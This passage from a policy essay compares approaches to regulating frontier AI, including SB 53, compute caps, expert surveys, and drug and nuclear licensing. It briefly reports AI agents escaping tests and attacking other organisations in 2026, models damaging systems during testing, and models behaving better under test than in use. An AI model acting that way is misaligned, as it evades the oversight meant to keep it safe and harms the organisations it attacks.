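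Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, had already used this reasoning to criticise the voluntary promises that later became safety frameworks. They argued that companies could break those promises without penalty. Companies could also keep developing a model until someone showed it was dangerous, whereas companies in other high-risk industries normally have to show first that their plans are safe. The tests covered only dangers that someone had thought of, and no company knew how to control AI more capable than people. SB 53 partly addresses the lack of penalties by making large developers liable for ignoring their own frameworks, but it still doesn't require them to show first that their plans are safe.

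Miotti and Wasil proposed a worldwide ban on using more than 10^24 operations to train a model, a hundredth of California's threshold. The only exception would be an international laboratory run by the participating governments. Between a lower threshold and the cap, a company could train a model only after giving regulators positive evidence that it would be safe. Miotti and Wasil acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to produce such evidence, so this middle tier would also amount to a ban at first. Governments would also build a "kill switch" for halting training runs and withdrawing models, and regularly rehearse using it.

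The laboratory would have to keep lowering the cap as training became more efficient. At the sixfold yearly rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, an ability that took 10^24 operations to train in 2023 would take only about 4.6 x 10^21 three years later. A single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips could perform that many in under three weeks. Efficiency probably improves less for training runs this small, but the cap would still face the same monitoring problem as licensing. The laboratory would also be the extreme case of what opponents of licensing fear, since nobody else could legally build the most powerful models.

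### Whether weak laws lead to strong ones

A weak law could also do harm if it made a strong one less likely. Legislators might think they had dealt with the problem, and campaigners might spend years working for a disclosure bill instead of a ban. Suppose a weak law would remove 4% of the risk and a strong one 80%. If passing the weak law lowered the chance of the strong one by five percentage points, its benefit would be cancelled out (0.05 × 80% = 4%), and any larger drop would increase the risk overall. If it raised that chance by five points, its benefit would double.

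Dickens looked for evidence of which effect is more common and found it inconclusive. The most rigorous research he found was a 1983 review of experiments on the "foot in the door" effect, in which people who grant a small request become more willing to grant a larger one. The results were mixed, and some showed the opposite effect. The experiments also studied individuals, who may behave quite differently from legislatures.

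American drug regulation grew from weak to strong. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) write that a 1906 law let federal officials inspect medicines and remove them from sale, but not block them beforehand. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. The delay was partly because researchers had to develop pharmacology, statistics and clinical trials before the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could demand good evidence, so officials would have had few standards of evidence to enforce under a strict law in 1906.

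Cigarette regulation took the opposite course because the mild federal warning label came with limits on what states could do, whereas the 1906 drug law left Congress and the states free to go further. A weak law is therefore most dangerous to stronger ones when it forbids them, which is a reason to worry more about federal preemption than about SB 53. So far, the state AI laws look more like the drug laws. Illinois went further than California, and Governor Newsom's administration has since asked for stronger rules, though probably more because of the 2026 break-ins than because of SB 53.

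Congress also passed the drug laws only after disasters. In 1937, a company killed more than 100 people by selling a medicine dissolved in a poisonous solvent that it had not tested. Congress passed the stricter law within nine months, but reformers had been promoting a bill since 1933. The 1962 law followed thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects, and grew out of Senate hearings that had begun in 1959. The earlier work helped legislators act quickly once the public demanded it, but they still did not act until people had died. Carpenter and Ezell concede that this kind of gradual learning could fail for AI, because the worst harms may be hard to recover from.

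Even a ban would need some of what limited laws produce. Dickens points out that regulators cannot enforce limits unless they know who can build advanced AI. New York's register of large developers provides part of that information, and CAISI has staff who can test models. A compute cap would also require developers to disclose how much computing they use, and SB 53 does not require that disclosure.

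### Taking the bill on offer

Peter Salib's *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many* (2025) responds to a different group of critics, who accept that AI could cause a disaster and want a targeted law but oppose each one that a legislature considers. They objected that New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 1047 used vague terms, that states lacked the money to enforce them, and that compliance would burden small companies more than large ones. Salib replies that these complaints apply to almost any law, and that they justify rejecting a bill only if the critic can describe a better one and has reason to think it will pass.

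He is sceptical of AI regulation in general and thinks the average AI bill is terrible. This strengthens his argument, because if most bills are bad, defeating a good one will probably lead to a worse law or none. He also notes that Congress can override state laws later if they start to conflict, so there is no need to ban them in advance.

Events have mostly supported him. He expected states to copy one another's rules instead of inventing incompatible ones, and New York and Illinois did. He also doubted that Congress would act soon, and so far it has not. SB 1047 is a partial counterexample, because its opponents defeated it and a year later got SB 53, which requires much less of developers. Those who thought SB 1047 too burdensome gained by opposing it, though California had no frontier AI law during that year.

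The argument also counts against supporters of hard limits, since no government is offering the treaty they want. Dickens largely agrees. He would prefer campaigners to spend their time on strong measures, but they give up little by publicly supporting SB 53, because no stronger bill was competing with it. Accepting a federal bill that overrides state laws, however, means giving up the stronger state laws that Bullock expects.

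### What experts judged

Two surveys asked experts to compare particular measures. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study done for the research organisation RAND. In this method, experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Uuk and colleagues surveyed a broader group in 2024 about measures against several large-scale risks from general-purpose AI.

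| Study | Experts | What they judged | Best-rated measures | Outside audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romanosky and colleagues | 24, all based in the United States | Desirability and feasibility of 11 kinds of law and policy | Incentives to find and disclose risks; voluntary safety standards | Mandatory audits among the least promising |
| Uuk and colleagues | 76, from several fields and countries | Effectiveness and technical feasibility of 27 measures | Incident reporting and sharing of security information; risk assessments before release | 62–87% considered audits before release effective, depending on the risk |

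The two studies reached opposite results on audits largely because they asked different questions. Uuk and colleagues asked whether a measure would reduce a risk and whether it was technically possible. At least 91% of their experts thought each measure was technically possible, so that question hardly separated good ideas from bad ones, and it left out politics. The RAND panel judged whether a legal requirement was desirable and feasible, and an expert who thinks audits work can still doubt that a legislature should require them or ever will. The panel also met in January and February 2025, as a president opposed to AI safety rules took office, and its members became more pessimistic about feasibility over the three rounds.

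Illinois has since passed an audit requirement. This fits the RAND study's conclusion that progress would depend on states and voluntary efforts, because its experts saw little chance of comprehensive federal action within five to ten years. The two panels agreed more about disclosure, which both rated highly. But even the highest-rated measure could leave most of the danger in place.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) addresses sufficiency more directly. In late 2025, the researchers asked 272 experts how likely various AI risks were to cause a catastrophe within five years. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or over $100 billion in losses. Each expert gave one estimate for business as usual and another for what would happen if companies and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce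 the risks.

The average estimate fell from 21.5% to 12% for AI with dangerous capabilities, from 21% to 12% for weapons and cyberattacks, and from about 17% to 7% for harm caused by competition between developers. On these figures, sensible measures would roughly halve the risk. Saeri and colleagues conclude that governments need to do considerably more, because many industries would consider a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years intolerable.

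The study never specified the pragmatic measures, so one expert may have imagined published safety plans and another a licensing agency. The probabilities may also be too high, since participants in forecasting tournaments have given estimates below 1%, though for much larger disasters. The experts' estimates for concentration of power may be more useful. They put the chance of a catastrophe from AI-driven concentration of power at 18%, close to their figure for weapons, and pragmatic measures lowered it only to 11%. A policy that made a bioweapon less likely by putting AI under one organisation's control could therefore increase a danger that these experts took almost as seriously.

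### The record of drug approval

Supporters of licensing often cite the FDA, which can keep a drug off the market until it is satisfied with the test results. Its most famous success was keeping thalidomide off the US market. An American company applied to sell the drug, already popular in Europe, in September 1960. Under the law at the time, the company could have started selling it after 60 days if the FDA did not object. The FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the evidence inadequate and sent the application back. Thalidomide harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, but only 17 known cases occurred in the United States, where the company had given samples to doctors. The FDA later reviewed more than 3,400 products approved before 1962 and found about 30% of them ineffective.

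Approval also delayed useful drugs or kept companies from developing them. Sam Peltzman calculated in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the 1962 law to 16 a year afterwards. The law did not cause all of the decline, because innovation also slowed in Britain. Better evidence on delay comes from a 1992 reform that let the FDA charge companies fees and hire more reviewers. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster access to drugs saved the equivalent of 140,000–310,000 years of life, while unsafe drugs approved under the new system took away at most 56,000. The earlier delays had done serious harm, but patients who died waiting for a drug were much harder to identify than those harmed by an unsafe one.

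The agency became very powerful. Carpenter argued in *Reputation and Power* (2010) that drug companies follow even its informal wishes because they will need its approval again. It has also shown signs of capture. Industry fees now pay for about two-thirds of its work on human drugs. In 2021, the agency approved the Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm although none of its outside advisers had voted in favour. A congressional investigation later found that agency staff had worked unusually closely with the manufacturer.

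Carpenter and Ezell explain that a drug regulator's power to refuse approval strengthens its testing requirements. A company has to run the tests the regulator wants because it cannot sell the drug without them, and it has to behave well because its profits depend on future approvals. This pressure weakens once a drug is on the market. Companies promised 85 follow-up studies for the drugs approved in 2008, but had completed only 26 five years later. An AI law that gives regulators no power to block a release may get similarly poor compliance from the start.

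But frontier AI lacks much of what makes drug approval work. Carpenter and Ezell describe four main difficulties:

- A drug is a fixed molecule, while anyone who fine-tunes a model or connects it to new tools may change its risks. A regulator would have to decide which changes need fresh approval.
- Drug reviewers know to look for problems such as liver damage and can estimate how often they occur. AI testers have no similar statistics on catastrophes, and a model may behave better in a test than in use.
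- A failed drug can sit safely on a shelf, but someone can steal an unreleased model. The Hugging Face break-in adds another danger, since those models did damage during the testing that an approval system would have required.
- A developer can move to a country with weaker rules, and the harm could still reach everyone.

Approval is easiest when a few large companies do the work in ways an outsider can see. The comparison is better on this point, because frontier training needs huge amounts of computing power in large data centres. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that the conditions for approval may not yet exist but could develop, partly through experience with lighter rules.

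### The record of reactor licensing

Nuclear power has an excellent safety record in the United States, where no member of the public is known to have died from radiation released by a commercial reactor. Even the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island exposed nearby residents to a smaller average dose than a chest X-ray does. Licensing is part of the reason. American regulators required full containment buildings, and the Soviet reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986 did not have one. The industry's own inspections after 1979 probably helped as well.

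The same system helped make new reactors slow and expensive to build, though researchers disagree about how much it contributed. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, partly because electricity demand grew more slowly than expected and interest rates were high. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues (2020) found that indirect expenses such as engineering and supervision caused more than half of the rise in construction costs between 1976 and 1987. Changing safety rules and poor management each created some of that work. Two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, finished in 2023 and 2024, were about seven years late and cost more than twice the original estimate.

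Caution about nuclear reactors also harmed people exposed to coal pollution. After Three Mile Island, federal inspectors became stricter, and in 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority shut two large nuclear plants over safety concerns. Edson Severnini (2017) found that coal plants replaced nearly all the lost electricity, and that babies born afterwards in the most polluted areas weighed less. A regulator that people blame for nuclear accidents but not for coal smoke has a reason to be too strict. An AI licensing agency would have a similar reason, because people would blame it for a disaster it had allowed but not for a medical discovery it had delayed.

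US nuclear regulators were powerful, but the industry had captured them. The first, the Atomic Energy Commission, also promoted nuclear power, and Congress split it up in 1974 largely because of that conflict. Its successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, can stop any reactor from opening, yet it has been lenient with plants already running. In late 2001, it let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone an inspection by several weeks. Workers then found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's lid, leaving less than a centimetre of steel to hold in the pressure. The commission's inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced the decision to allow the delay.

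Control of a licensing agency can also change hands. In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months, and in June he dismissed one of its members. Faster decisions may well be an improvement, but an AI licensing agency that Congress designed to be careful and independent could also come under a president's control and still have the power to block companies.

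### Where the two sides really differ

People who disagree about hard limits often agree about what SB 53 does. They disagree more about the dangers and about the governments that would respond.

**How soon danger comes.** Drug regulation took 56 years to go from removing bad products to requiring proof that new ones worked. AI legislation is moving faster, but California legislators proposed annual audits in 2024, and the first compulsory ones will not begin until 2028, in Illinois. Someone who expects a catastrophe by then cannot rely on gradual improvement. However, an early danger does not automatically favour the strongest policy. Miotti and Wasil envisaged most major AI powers signing a treaty within a year of the November 2023 AI safety summit in Britain, and three years later there is still no treaty. If only two years remain, a short pause or better security at a few laboratories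 may be more realistic than a worldwide cap.

The case for limited measures is much stronger if small failures precede large ones. In 2026, AI agents escaped from tests and attacked other organisations before any of them caused a catastrophe, so loss of control has already produced warnings. Misuse may not produce any, because a group that used AI to make a virus might succeed the first time, with no earlier incident for a developer to report. Warnings also help only if governments act on them, which they have been slow to do since the Hugging Face break-in.

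**How far people can trust the government.** Supporters of licensing can point to thalidomide and the safety of American reactors, and opponents to Davis-Besse, Aduhelm and the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic. Someone who fears both AI and the officials who would control it might prefer a hard limit that leaves officials little discretion, such as a cap on training that a legislature writes into law and courts enforce. But somebody would have to keep adjusting the cap as training methods improved, and an official with that job would regain much of the discretion the cap was supposed to remove.
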